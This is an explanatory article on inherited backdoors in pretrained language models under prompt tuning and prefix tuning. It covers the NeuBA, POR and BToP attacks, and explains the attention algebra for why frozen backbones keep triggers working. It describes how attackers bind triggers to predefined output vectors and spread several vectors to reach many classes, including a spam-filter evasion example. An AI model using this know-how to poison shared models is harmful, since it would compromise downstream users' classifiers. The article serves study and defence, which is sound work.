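# Inherited backdoors in prompt-tuned and prefix-tuned language models

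## Prompt-based adaptation and inherited backdoors

Most people who need a text classifier download a pretrained language model rather than train one from scratch. This model, called the *backbone*, is a neural network that has already learned to predict words from a very large body of text, and users adapt it to their own task, such as sorting reviews, filtering spam or finding names in documents. Anyone can upload a model to a public hub such as Hugging Face, which already held more than 60,000 models when Wei, Meng and colleagues published *LMSanitator* (2023), a study of tampered backbones. The hub's maintainers have no practical way to check each one.

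A *backdoor*, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or sentence structure, called the *trigger*. An *inherited backdoor* is already in the backbone when the user downloads it and still works in the classifier the user builds from it. Whether a backdoor survives depends a good deal on how the user adapts the backbone, above all on whether the adaptation changes the backbone's own weights.

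### One review, four methods

One example in *P-Tuning v2* by Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) is the review "Amazing movie!", which a model might be asked to label positive or negative. The backbone is a masked language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which learned during pretraining to fill in missing words in a sentence. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces an output vector at every position. The large version of RoBERTa has 355 million parameters, 24 layers and output vectors of 1,024 numbers.

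In *full fine-tuning*, the user leaves the review unchanged and adds a small new layer, called a classification head, to the backbone. The head converts the output vector at a special token that represents the whole input into two scores, one per class. Training adjusts every weight in the head and the backbone. A two-class head needs only about two thousand weights, but they start out random, so the head can't classify reviews reliably until it is trained on the user's examples.

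*Prompt-based fine-tuning* does without the head. The user wraps the review in a template with a blank. For film reviews, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, suggest putting "It was a ___ movie." in front of the text. The backbone then does what it did in pretraining and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. A *verbalizer* converts those probabilities into a class. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, define it as a function that maps each class to one vocabulary word, with no word serving two classes. If "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative, these are the *label words*. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) gives the rule for the probability of a class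 *y*:

p(y | x) = p_M(v(y) | P(x)) / Σ_y′ p_M(v(y′) | P(x))

Here P(x) is the review inside its template, v(y) is the label word for *y*, p_M is the probability that the model assigns at the blank, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.12 and "terrible" 0.03, the probability of the positive class is 0.12 / 0.15, or 0.8. The remaining 0.85, spread over words like "long" and "French", does not affect the result.

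Training again adjusts the whole backbone, but it needs few examples because the backbone has already been trained to fill blanks. Xu and colleagues used 16 examples per class on four of their six tasks and 64 on the two harder ones. The choice of label words also affects accuracy. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) held the template fixed and found that "great/terrible" gave better accuracy than "good/bad", which did better than "cat/dog". Accuracy was lowest when the words were swapped so that "terrible" meant positive.

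*Prompt tuning* leaves the backbone as the user downloaded it. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) replaces the wording of a prompt with a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of trainable vectors that need not match any real word. If E is the matrix of word vectors for the review and P is the soft prompt, the backbone receives [P; E], and training changes only P to make the right answer more probable. The paper uses T5, which generates its answer as text. With a masked model, the class still comes from the label words at the blank. A soft prompt of five vectors for the largest T5 has 20,480 parameters, compared with 11 billion in the backbone.

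Prompt tuning is less accurate than full fine-tuning on smaller models. In Liu and colleagues' tests for *P-Tuning v2*, RoBERTa-large correctly answered 86.9% of the yes/no questions in the BoolQ dataset after full fine-tuning, but only 62.3% after prompt tuning. With a 10-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning scored 88.7% and prompt tuning 88.8%.

*Prefix tuning* also freezes the backbone, but it trains vectors at every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, add these vectors to the keys and values that attention uses to combine information from different positions. They developed the method for generating text and matched full fine-tuning on some tasks while training 0.1% as many parameters. *P-Tuning v2* applies the idea to classification and replaces the verbalizer with a new classification head. It brought RoBERTa-large to 84.8% on the BoolQ test above. The head accounts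 for little of the improvement, since Liu and colleagues measured 96.3% with a head and 95.8% with label words on a standard set of film reviews. With the head, however, the class is decided by the output at the special token instead of the output at the blank.

| Method | What training changes | What stays fixed | Where the class comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The whole backbone and a new head | Nothing | The new head |
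| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The whole backbone | The template's wording and the verbalizer | Label words at the blank |
| Prompt tuning | A soft prompt at the input | The whole backbone | Label words at the blank |
| Prefix tuning (as in P-tuning v2) | Vectors in every layer and a new head | The whole backbone | The new head |

### What the papers call these methods

Researchers use these names loosely, which matters here because it often hides whether the backbone stayed frozen. Lester and colleagues use "prompt tuning" for one particular method. *P-Tuning v2* uses the term for a whole class of methods, as do Wei and colleagues, who include both soft prompts at the input and vectors at every layer. Wei and colleagues also use "P-tuning" for the method of Lester and colleagues.

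The original P-tuning is harder to classify because its backbone was not always frozen. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, inserted trainable vectors at several points in a template and generated them with a small auxiliary network, which they discarded after training. They froze the backbone in tests of factual recall but trained it together with the prompt on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Lester and colleagues note this difference, and the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) lists P-tuning among the methods that tune both. Most later comparisons, including the one in *P-Tuning v2*, freeze the backbone but still call the method P-tuning. A P-tuning result is therefore weak evidence about inheritance unless the reader knows whether the backbone was frozen.

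Despite their similar names, "prompt-based fine-tuning" updates all of the backbone's weights and "prompt tuning" updates none. The survey's labels are clumsy but exact. It calls the former "fixed-prompt LM tuning" and the latter "fixed-LM prompt tuning".

Recent work defines the methods more clearly and applies them to much larger models. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt tuning and prefix tuning as baselines on Llama 3 models, where prompt tuning trains vectors at the input and prefix tuning trains keys and values in each layer. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (Snegha A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction on models of 1 to 24 billion parameters, though it calls both methods "prefix-based".

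From here on, *prompt tuning* means training a soft prompt at the input of a frozen backbone, and includes P-tuning. *Prefix tuning* means training vectors in every layer of a frozen backbone, and includes P-tuning v2.

### What the attacker does and what the user does

A backdoored model is usually defined as one that assigns a clean input *x* to its correct class *y*, but assigns the same input with a trigger *t* inserted to a class *y\** that the attacker prefers. For example, it might label "Amazing movie!" as positive, but label it as negative when a rare string of letters follows it. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants it to stay close to that of an untampered model, because users will check it before they deploy the classifier. On a fake-review detection task, Xu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 85.9% with an ordinary backbone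 and 83.8% with a poisoned one. Few users would see a two-point gap as a sign of sabotage, particularly as they have no untampered version to compare with.

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what each party knows and can do, is much the same throughout this literature. Wei and colleagues state it most fully. An attacker trains backdoors into an open model and uploads the result. A user downloads the model and trains a prompt or prefix on clean data. The attacker then sends the finished system an input containing a trigger. The attacker never sees the user's training data or knows the task or the design of the prompt and head. Wei and colleagues needed less than 70 minutes on a single consumer graphics card to poison RoBERTa-large.

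An attacker who does not know the classes cannot bind a trigger to one of them, so the backdoor has to be *task-agnostic*. The attacker makes the backbone produce a fixed output vector whenever the trigger is present, and the user's training determines which class that vector falls into. The attacker therefore plants several triggers and tests them afterwards. Wei and colleagues give the example of a spammer who publishes a backbone and advertises it as good for spam detection. The spammer later queries a mail filter to find out whether it contains the backdoor, and picks a trigger that gets messages through.

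The most questionable assumption is that the user picks the poisoned copy, and Xu and colleagues concede that this limits how often the attack could happen. But a frozen backbone can serve many tasks at once, each with its own small prompt, so a single bad download may compromise several systems. Wei and colleagues examined two poisoned backbones, each with six backdoors, that the researchers behind an attack called NeuBA had made available for download on Hugging Face.

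Two related threats should be distinguished from inherited backdoors. In the first, an attacker poisons a soft prompt and persuades the user to adopt it, while the backbone may be clean. Wei and colleagues think this is less realistic, since users can easily train their own prompts. The second threat is adversarial triggers, which exploit accidents of pretraining and can affect a backbone that nobody has tampered with. Xu and colleagues searched an untampered RoBERTa for short strings of words that mislead classifiers built on it, and their most effective set of strings succeeded on 49.9% of inputs on average.

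How well a planted backdoor survives adaptation depends on *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier abilities as new training overwrites its weights. Forgetting is usually a drawback, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues suggest it as a reason why fine-tuned models sometimes recalled fewer facts than frozen ones with a trained prompt. With a poisoned backbone, however, it helps the user, because training may overwrite the backdoor. Wei and colleagues put a backdoor into RoBERTa-base and adapted the model to sort news stories by topic. Under full fine-tuning the attack weakened as they added training data, but with the backbone frozen it stayed strong however much data they used.

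### Counting a successful attack

The *attack success rate* is the standard measure of how well a backdoor works, but studies define it in different ways. A *target-label count* uses one trigger and one class that the attacker wants. If that class is "positive", the rate is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classifies as positive. Xu et al. and Wei et al. use an *any-trigger count*. They insert each of the attacker's triggers into an input in turn (six triggers in the main backdoor experiments) and record a success if at least one makes the model misclassify it. Xu et al. apply this only to inputs that the model classified correctly before a trigger was inserted.

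For the same inputs and triggers, the any-trigger count is always at least as high as the count of hits on the attacker's chosen class, because every such hit is also a wrong answer. It is usually higher. When a task has more than two classes, a sports story classified as business counts as a success even if the attacker wanted politics. Trying several triggers also raises the count. If each of six triggers independently flipped a fifth of all reviews, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, of them. If three triggers always produced "positive" and three always produced "negative", each would change the answer for only half of a balanced set of reviews, but the any-trigger count would be 100% because every review would have some trigger that flips it.

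The any-trigger count allows a new choice of trigger for every input, whereas the spammer in the example above chooses once, for the class that lets mail through. There is still some justification for counting this way, because the spammer can try several triggers and keep the best.

The any-trigger rate is also well above zero on clean backbones. Xu and colleagues measured it using sets of three "triggers" made of random words, three or five words long. These scored between 4% and 33% after prompt-based fine-tuning, depending on the task, and between 1.6% and 11% after full fine-tuning. The comparison with planted triggers is rough, since those were single tokens and there were six of them. Even so, an any-trigger rate of 20% or 30% may reflect only the disturbance that stray words cause, and the same rate is stronger evidence of a backdoor in a fully fine-tuned model than in one adapted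 through a template. The planted triggers in the same study scored 98% or more on every task, which stray words cannot explain.

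## Why a frozen backbone keeps the trigger reachable

Training a soft prompt is a search for the vectors that bring the model's answers closest to the correct ones on the user's examples. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, write the objective as

P\* = argmin_P Σᵢ L(g([P; Xᵢ]), Yᵢ)

Here g is the frozen model, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are a training input and its correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Prefix tuning minimises the same sum by adjusting the parameters it trains.

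The user's examples are clean, so the training loss includes no reviews that contain a trigger. If two prompts have the same loss on clean reviews, training does not favor one that disables the backdoor over one that leaves it working. Wei and colleagues write that freezing the backbone makes a backdoor "immune to catastrophic forgetting". This is true of the weights, which stay exactly as the attacker left them, but the prompt could still weaken the model's response to a trigger without changing any weights.

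### How full fine-tuning differs

Full fine-tuning minimises the same kind of sum over the same clean examples, so the missing penalty can't by itself explain why backdoors fade under one method and persist under the other. The methods differ in what training changes. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explains that triggers rarely occur in ordinary text, so fine-tuning may leave them untouched, but it still alters the connections inside the network through which a trigger acts. Those connections also process clean inputs, so when training adjusts them to suit clean reviews, the response to the trigger changes too.

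*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports experiments with an attack called POR that fit this account. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews, and by 128,000 reviews the model had severely forgotten some of the triggers. Training for up to 25 passes over the same data had much less effect. The researchers' explanation was that later passes added no new information and the model had already converged. Once a model fits its clean examples, further training on them changes its weights little.

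Fine-tuning a whole model can remove a backdoor as a side effect, but not reliably. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that an attack designed to outlast fine-tuning still succeeded 67% of the time after the whole model was retrained on mathematics and programming tasks. Fine-tuning also tends to change the higher layers most, so a backdoor in the lower layers is better protected. Prompt-based fine-tuning updates every weight too, but on few examples. If forgetting depends on the amount of data, this method should leave most backdoors in place, which is consistent with the very high success rates that Xu and colleagues measured.

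A prompt, like the backbone's weights, acts on both clean and triggered inputs, so training it on clean reviews could accidentally disturb a backdoor, as full fine-tuning does. How much it can disturb the backdoor depends on how the model combines the prompt with the rest of the input.

### Attention with a prefix

The attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which do the same calculation with different weights. To compute the output at one position, a head compares a *query* vector from that position with a *key* vector from every position, which gives each token j a score sⱼ. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, Z, so that they add up to one. It then uses the resulting shares aⱼ to average the tokens' *value* vectors vⱼ:

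aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z

o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

A prefix supplies extra keys and values. Let S be the total of their exponentiated scores, and let λ = S / (Z + S) be the prefix's share of the new total. The scores of the ordinary tokens do not change, but the head now divides them by Z + S instead of Z. The new shares and the new output are

aⱼ′ = exp(sⱼ) / (Z + S) = (1 − λ) aⱼ

o′ = (1 − λ) o + λ b

where b is an average of the prefix's values, weighted by their scores. With a prefix of one vector, b is the same for every input.

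*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix shrinks every ordinary token's share of attention by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. If a head gives "terrible" three times as much attention as "movie", it does so under every prefix. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this by adding a prefix to the first layer of LLaMA, an open language model. Relative attention over the text did not change, and the prefix shifted the output in a constant direction.

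Petrov and colleagues did not study backdoors, so applying their result to triggers is an inference. Within a single layer, a prefix can't increase a head's attention to the review relative to the trigger. It can only reduce attention to both by the same factor and add its own values to the head's output. Full fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the queries and keys, so it can change that balance.

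The same algebra applies to soft prompts, with a qualification for masked models. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a soft prompt in a causal decoder, where each position receives information only from earlier ones, acts exactly like a prefix at the first layer only. The prompt comes before the review, so the review cannot affect it at any depth. In a masked model like RoBERTa, positions also receive information from later ones, so above the first layer the vectors at the prompt's positions depend on the review and any trigger in it. The ratios still hold within each layer, but b varies with the input in ways that Petrov and colleagues' formula for a fixed prefix does not capture.

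*A Categorical Atlas* also proves that no prefix leaves a head unchanged on every input, because exponentials are always positive and so λ is never zero. The size of the change is what matters for a backdoor.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker inserts a one-token trigger into a ten-word review. When an attention head computes the output at the special token, the trigger has an attention score of 4 and each of the ten words has a score of 0. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. *Obliviate* (2024) reports that in models poisoned with POR, triggers have significantly higher attention scores toward the special token's output than other tokens do.

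Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the trigger gets 54.6 / 64.6 of the attention, or 84.5%. A prefix whose exponentiated scores total 20 lowers that to 54.6 / 84.6, or 64.5%. To lower it to 5%, the prefix needs a total of about 1,027. If the prefix has the same total when the trigger is absent, the ten words of a clean review together get only 10 / 1,037 of the attention, or about 1%.

| Prefix's total, S | Trigger's share in the triggered review | Ten words' share in the triggered review | Ten words' share in the clean review |
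|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prefix) | 84.5% | 15.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| 1,027 | 5.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The middle row is the most informative. There, a moderate prefix takes 67% of the attention that a clean review would otherwise receive, but only 24% of the trigger's. These percentages are the values of λ, the prefix's share, which is smaller for the triggered review because the trigger's high score makes Z larger. A moderate prefix therefore weakens the review much more than the backdoor.

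The prefix could also cancel the trigger instead of drowning it out. With S = 20, its average value b would have to be −2.73 times the trigger's value vector to remove the trigger's contribution completely. But a clean review has no trigger to cancel, so the same prefix would shift the output by −1.82 times that vector. A classifier trained along with the prefix might learn to tolerate a constant shift, but nothing in clean data would lead training to pick this particular one.

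Each layer adds the output of its heads to the vector already at that position, and other heads may carry the review's content even if this one does not. A prefix that dominated one head's attention would therefore not necessarily ruin the classifier or stop the trigger, which can also act through the other heads.

### What a prefix can learn

Petrov and colleagues tested how the limit affects very small transformers in practice. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, but a prefix of one vector scored 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

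Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained a second model on four tasks, which were sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on any chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a larger model trained on the same tasks, a prefix also learned to combine two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix reached 1% accuracy on counting how often each digit occurs, which needed a new skill.

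The paper concludes from these results that a prefix that can't overwrite a model's skills will not destroy the useful ones. By the same reasoning, it will not destroy a backdoor, which can be seen as another skill the model acquired before the user downloaded it. Petrov and colleagues also argue that, since adversarial prompts can still bring out undesirable behaviour, current safety training methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them".

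But masking may be all that a user needs, and the four-task experiment shows that a prefix can mask a skill very well. With the prefix for sorting upwards, the model's accuracy at sorting downwards fell from 25% to 0%. The skill was still in the weights, but it no longer affected the output. So a backdoor that survives in the frozen weights may not survive in the finished classifier. The training data suppressed the unwanted skill because every example penalised the answers of the other three tasks, but no clean review penalises the answer that a trigger produces.

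The experiments also cast doubt on a common explanation for why backdoors persist. Both *Obliviate* and *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) attribute persistence to the small number of parameters that the user trains. That number can't fully explain it, because a small LoRA update to the weights learned the counting task with exactly as many parameters as a prefix that failed at it. Where the parameters act also seems to matter. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines LoRA's own trouble with backdoors.

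### Selective prefixes and deeper layers

The prefix's total score depends on the query, so it can change when a trigger is present, although the worked example assumed it stays the same. Suppose one prefix vector scores 0 on clean reviews, which gives S = 1 and leaves the ten words with 91% of the attention. If the same vector scored 6.9 whenever the trigger was present, S would rise to about 1,000 and the trigger's share of the attention would drop to roughly 5%. Such a prefix would neutralise the backdoor with almost no effect on clean reviews.

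At the special token or the blank, a prefix can't respond selectively to the trigger in the first layer, because the query there comes only from that token and its position. It can in higher layers, where the vector at that position carries information from the rest of the input and a backdoor that strongly alters the vector gives the prefix something to respond to. There is little sign that ordinary training produces such prefixes. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the distribution of attention across the prefix positions was nearly constant for all inputs. Their inputs did not contain triggers, so this is weak evidence about backdoors.

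Deeper layers weaken the limit in another way. The ratio between two tokens is fixed only as long as the layer's inputs are, and a prefix in one layer changes the inputs to the next. Petrov and colleagues analyzed two attention layers with nothing between them. In the second layer, the score between two positions gains three terms: a constant, one that depends only on the position sending the query, and one that depends only on the position receiving it. A prefix still can't change the rule for how the two positions interact, as full fine-tuning can. But the added terms might be enough to suppress a trigger, since a defender would want a term that lowers one token's score whichever position the query comes from.

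Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* and argue that the single-layer analysis does not describe large models. They trained prefixes for two chat models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and plotted the attention in the final layer. After removing the prefix positions and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one, they found patterns that differed markedly from those of the original models. If the first-layer result held in every layer, the patterns would have been identical.

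They also compared internal representations using centred kernel alignment, a measure that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. At layer 18 of the Qwen model, similarity to the original was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. With LoRA, which changes the weights, it was 0.998. A frozen backbone can evidently behave quite differently from the downloaded model, and the difference grows as the prefix gets longer.

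This is consistent with the algebra, which Wang, Chen and colleagues also use, but it means that "a prefix can't change attention" is false for a deep model. However, the claim goes further than the evidence supports. The attention plots cover only one example from each of two datasets, and the similarity scores do not isolate attention, because mixing in prefix values at varying strengths would also change the representations.

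The changes were not especially useful either. On a test with 28 emotion labels, the LLaMA model reached 5.6% accuracy with prefix tuning and 32.7% with full fine-tuning, though both methods had only a handful of examples to learn from. These experiments did not test a poisoned model, but the result suggests that a long prefix may change a backdoored model's response to a trigger quite a lot, though in no particular direction, and might weaken the trigger by luck.

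### What a prompt could do in principle

Several proofs suggest that the right prompt could make a model do almost anything. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues show that there is a transformer that can approximate any sufficiently smooth sequence-to-sequence function, given the right prompt. Their construction in effect stores all the functions in the weights and uses the prompt to look one up.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that even a single attention head, given a suitable prefix, can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, meaning a function of vectors of fixed length. Each prefix vector mainly affects inputs close to it, so enough of them together can approximate the whole function. A prefix like this could in theory correct a model's output near triggered inputs and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

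These theorems are compatible with the earlier limit, as Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers. The prefix still leaves attention over the input's own tokens unchanged. Its expressive power comes from the values it adds, which attention can combine into any smooth function. The earlier paper also softened its claim. The abstract of the 2023 workshop version called prompting and prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, while the published 2024 version says "potentially less expressive".

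The theorems do not guarantee anything about a downloaded model, because the proofs in both papers use frozen weights chosen to make them work. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out this limitation in this line of research. The prefixes may also be extremely long. For vectors of only nine numbers, the length that Petrov and colleagues prove sufficient grows as 1/ε³⁷⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the length by more than 10¹¹³. Shorter prefixes may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that, or whether training would find them.

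Prompt tuning is more limited when the model's weights haven't been specially chosen to make it work. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any single-layer transformer there are sets of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit. Both inputs end in the same token but differ before it, and the model must produce a specific output at that token for each. The prompt's contribution there points in the same direction for both inputs, and sometimes no single direction works for both. In the researchers' tests, lengthening the prompt stopped helping beyond a certain point, while training the layer's other weights reduced the error almost to zero.

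A clean review and its triggered copy form a similar pair, since the classifier reads both at the same special token or blank. So for some backdoors in a one-layer model, there may be no prompt that gives the right output for both. The theorem does not identify any such backdoors, and models with 24 layers have more ways to avoid the problem.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested the limits of prompt tuning. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then tuned them to narrower tasks. A soft prompt of six vectors was enough for a transformer to make theoretically optimal predictions for a coin that landed heads 20% of the time. Soft prompts failed when the coin's bias could be either 20% or 80%, even with 25 vectors, but training all the weights succeeded. They suggest that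 a prompt works like evidence about the task, and more evidence tends to narrow the possibilities to one rather than keep two open.

In another test, soft prompts steered an untrained transformer to nearly the best possible predictions, so they can evidently do more than select skills from earlier training. But the predictions got rapidly worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. The analogy with triggers is loose, but like the objective, it suggests that a prompt may control a model closely on inputs like those it was trained on and very little on others, such as triggered reviews.

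### What the clean examples leave open

A prompt that suppresses the backdoor may well exist, particularly in a deep model, but clean examples do not single it out from the other prompts that classify clean reviews well. Which of these prompts training finds depends on the starting point and the data, and training never tests the response to the trigger. The theory does not rule out a weak response but gives no reason to expect one, and the arithmetic above suggests that a strong trigger can withstand a good deal of incidental disturbance.

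*Obliviate* reports direct evidence for this explanation from experiments with poisoned RoBERTa models. Methods that train few parameters left the output for a triggered input close to the vector the attacker had chosen, while full fine-tuning moved the output far enough away for the model to predict the correct class.

This argument assumes that the trigger never occurs in the user's training data. If it does occur there, with correct labels, the sum at the start of this argument gains terms that penalise the backdoor, and training will favour prompts that weaken it. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer rare strings to common words. A user who discovered the trigger, or a good substitute for it, could also add such terms deliberately. Defences that train a prompt to counter a backdoor are based on this idea.

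## Binding a trigger to a fixed output vector

Clean training data does little to counter a backdoor, but the backdoor still has to produce a wrong answer in a task that the attacker has never seen. An earlier attack called RIPPLES binds a trigger to a class in a labelled dataset that the attacker expects to resemble the user's. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, researchers tested how well this approach transfers by planting RIPPLES triggers using film reviews and then fine-tuning the models on other tasks. One copy of a trigger was enough to change the predicted class of a film review, but tweets labelled for abuse, which are only slightly longer, required 6.3 copies on average.

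The paper's own attack, POR (predefined output representation), needed an average of 1.1 copies of the trigger on the same tweets. It binds the trigger to a fixed output vector instead of a class, so the user's classifier puts all triggered inputs in the same class, whatever the classes are. POR was weaker on two collections of spam email, where it needed five or six copies per message, compared with about nine for RIPPLES.

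Three attacks share this idea. NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack) came first, in the 2021 preprint *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) published in a journal. POR followed, also in 2021. In 2022, Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to templates with a blank and called their attack BToP (backdoor triggers on prompt-based learning). The results come from an earlier generation of models. POR's researchers ran most of their tests on BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and left text generation to later work.

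### The common objective

Wei and colleagues express all three attacks as one minimisation over the backbone's weights θ:

min_θ λₑ E[Lₑ(f(x ⊕ t; θ), v)] + λᵤ E[Lᵤ(f(x; θ))]

Here x is a passage of ordinary text, x ⊕ t is the same passage with a trigger inserted, and f gives the output vector at the attacked position. The attacker chooses a *predefined vector* v for each trigger. E is the average over many passages. The *effectiveness loss* Lₑ measures how far the triggered output is from v, and the *utility loss* Lᵤ grows as the model's behaviour on clean text gets worse. The two λ set the balance between these losses.

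Without the utility loss, the output for clean text would also move to the predefined vector, and no classifier built on the backbone would work. Neither loss uses classes or labels, so the attacker needs only general text, such as Wikipedia articles.

| Attack | Position of the predefined vector | Effectiveness loss | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | The special token | Mean squared error | Filling in masked words |
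| POR | The special token, or others the attacker selects | Mean squared error | Matching the output vectors of a frozen clean copy |
| BToP | The blank | Euclidean distance | Filling in masked words |

The distance measure matters least. For an output f and a predefined vector v, each with d numbers, mean squared error is ‖f − v‖² / d and Euclidean distance is ‖f − v‖. Both are zero only when f equals v. Mean squared error penalises large errors more heavily, and its gradient shrinks as f approaches v.

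The utility losses matter more in practice. Wei and colleagues tested prefix-tuned classifiers on RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. With RoBERTa-base, they measured 76.9% accuracy on a clean backbone, 75.5% on one poisoned with POR and 70.2% on one poisoned with NeuBA. They suspect that some clean sentences set off the NeuBA backdoor. A mismatch in NeuBA's design may be the reason, since it places its vectors at the special token, while masked language modeling directly constrains the output at the masked position.

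For prompt-based classifiers, the position of the vector matters most. These classifiers get their answer at the blank, where a backdoor at the special token may have no effect. In triggered text, POR even trains the output at every position outside the target to stay close to the clean model's. Xu and colleagues therefore moved the vector to the blank. Wei and colleagues later attacked frozen backbones, pairing BToP with prompt tuning, and NeuBA and POR with prefix tuning.

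A "task-agnostic" attacker still has to anticipate which output the user's classifier will depend on, but can target more than one. In one experiment in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, the researchers gave one BERT model two triggers, one aimed at the special token's output vector and the other at the average of all the output vectors. Both still worked after fine-tuning, needing an average of 1.7 and 1.4 copies per review, respectively. In another experiment, they attacked the output at every position and fine-tuned the model to find names in text. Its accuracy on the names was 98.5% without a trigger and at most 0.05% with one.

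### Why attackers plant several vectors

A single predefined vector maps to only one class, which may not be the one the attacker wants. For example, a spammer gains nothing if their only trigger makes a filter label messages as spam.

POR's researchers start from a linear classification head. With two classes, the head's decision depends on the difference between the class scores, which has the form

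s(v) = w · v + b

where w and b come from the user's training. A positive s gives one class and a negative s the other. For the opposite vector, the difference is

s(−v) = −(w · v) + b

If w · v is larger in magnitude than b, these two results have different signs, so each trigger produces a different class. For example, w · v = 3 and b = 0.5 give 3.5 and −2.5. If w · v is 0.2 with the same b, the results are 0.7 and 0.3, and both triggers produce the same class.

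The attacker can't set w or b, but can add more pairs to raise the chance that at least one works. If a second pair is orthogonal to the first, its score depends on a different component of w, so a head that barely responds to the first pair may respond strongly to the second.

BToP's six vectors form three pairs of opposite vectors, and vectors from different pairs are orthogonal. Each vector has 1,024 entries, half of them 1 and half −1. Opposite vectors are 64 units apart and orthogonal ones about 45. In a two-class task, if the two vectors in at least one pair reliably produce different classes, the any-trigger success rate is 100%.

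Tasks with more than two classes are harder to cover, because a pair of opposite vectors reaches at most two classes. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* compares two layouts of output vectors, with results averaged over ten rounds of poisoning and fine-tuning. POR-1 has nine vectors that change step by step from all −1 to all 1, so neighbouring vectors agree in seven eighths of their entries. POR-2 has eight vectors placed like the corners of a cube, so any two differ in at least a third of their entries.

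On a task with four news topics, POR-1's triggers reached 75% of the classes and POR-2's reached 95%. On a task with nine classes, they reached 46% and 68%, and roughly doubling the number of triggers raised this to 58% and 82%. The researchers conclude that classes tend to occupy regions spread evenly around the output space, so spreading the vectors out reaches more of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe giving triggers "contrastive values" to produce different labels.

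Using several triggers also protects the attacker if some of them fail. The POR paper reports fine-tuning the poisoned BERT model released with NeuBA and testing its six triggers separately. One succeeded on 98.7% of inputs, while the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%. Six POR triggers averaged 78.3%, and the weakest reached 59.8%. This comparison comes from the researchers who developed POR, but the spread among NeuBA's triggers still shows a problem with counting an input as a success if any trigger works, since that count could hide five weak triggers.

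### BToP on few-shot classifiers

Xu and colleagues planted their six triggers in RoBERTa-large and adapted the model to six tasks with prompt-based fine-tuning. They tried four templates on each task. Two added some wording, such as "It was ___ ." for film reviews, and two added only the blank. In each pair, one template put the blank before the text and the other after it. The table gives averages over the four templates.

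| Task | Classes | Examples per class | Clean accuracy, clean backbone | Clean accuracy, poisoned backbone | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 2 | 64 | 85.9% | 83.8% | 99.7% |
| Fake news | 2 | 64 | 76.8% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
| Hate speech | 2 | 16 | 81.8% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 16 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 2 | 16 | 85.5% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
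| News topics | 4 | 16 | 87.1% | 86.0% | 100% |

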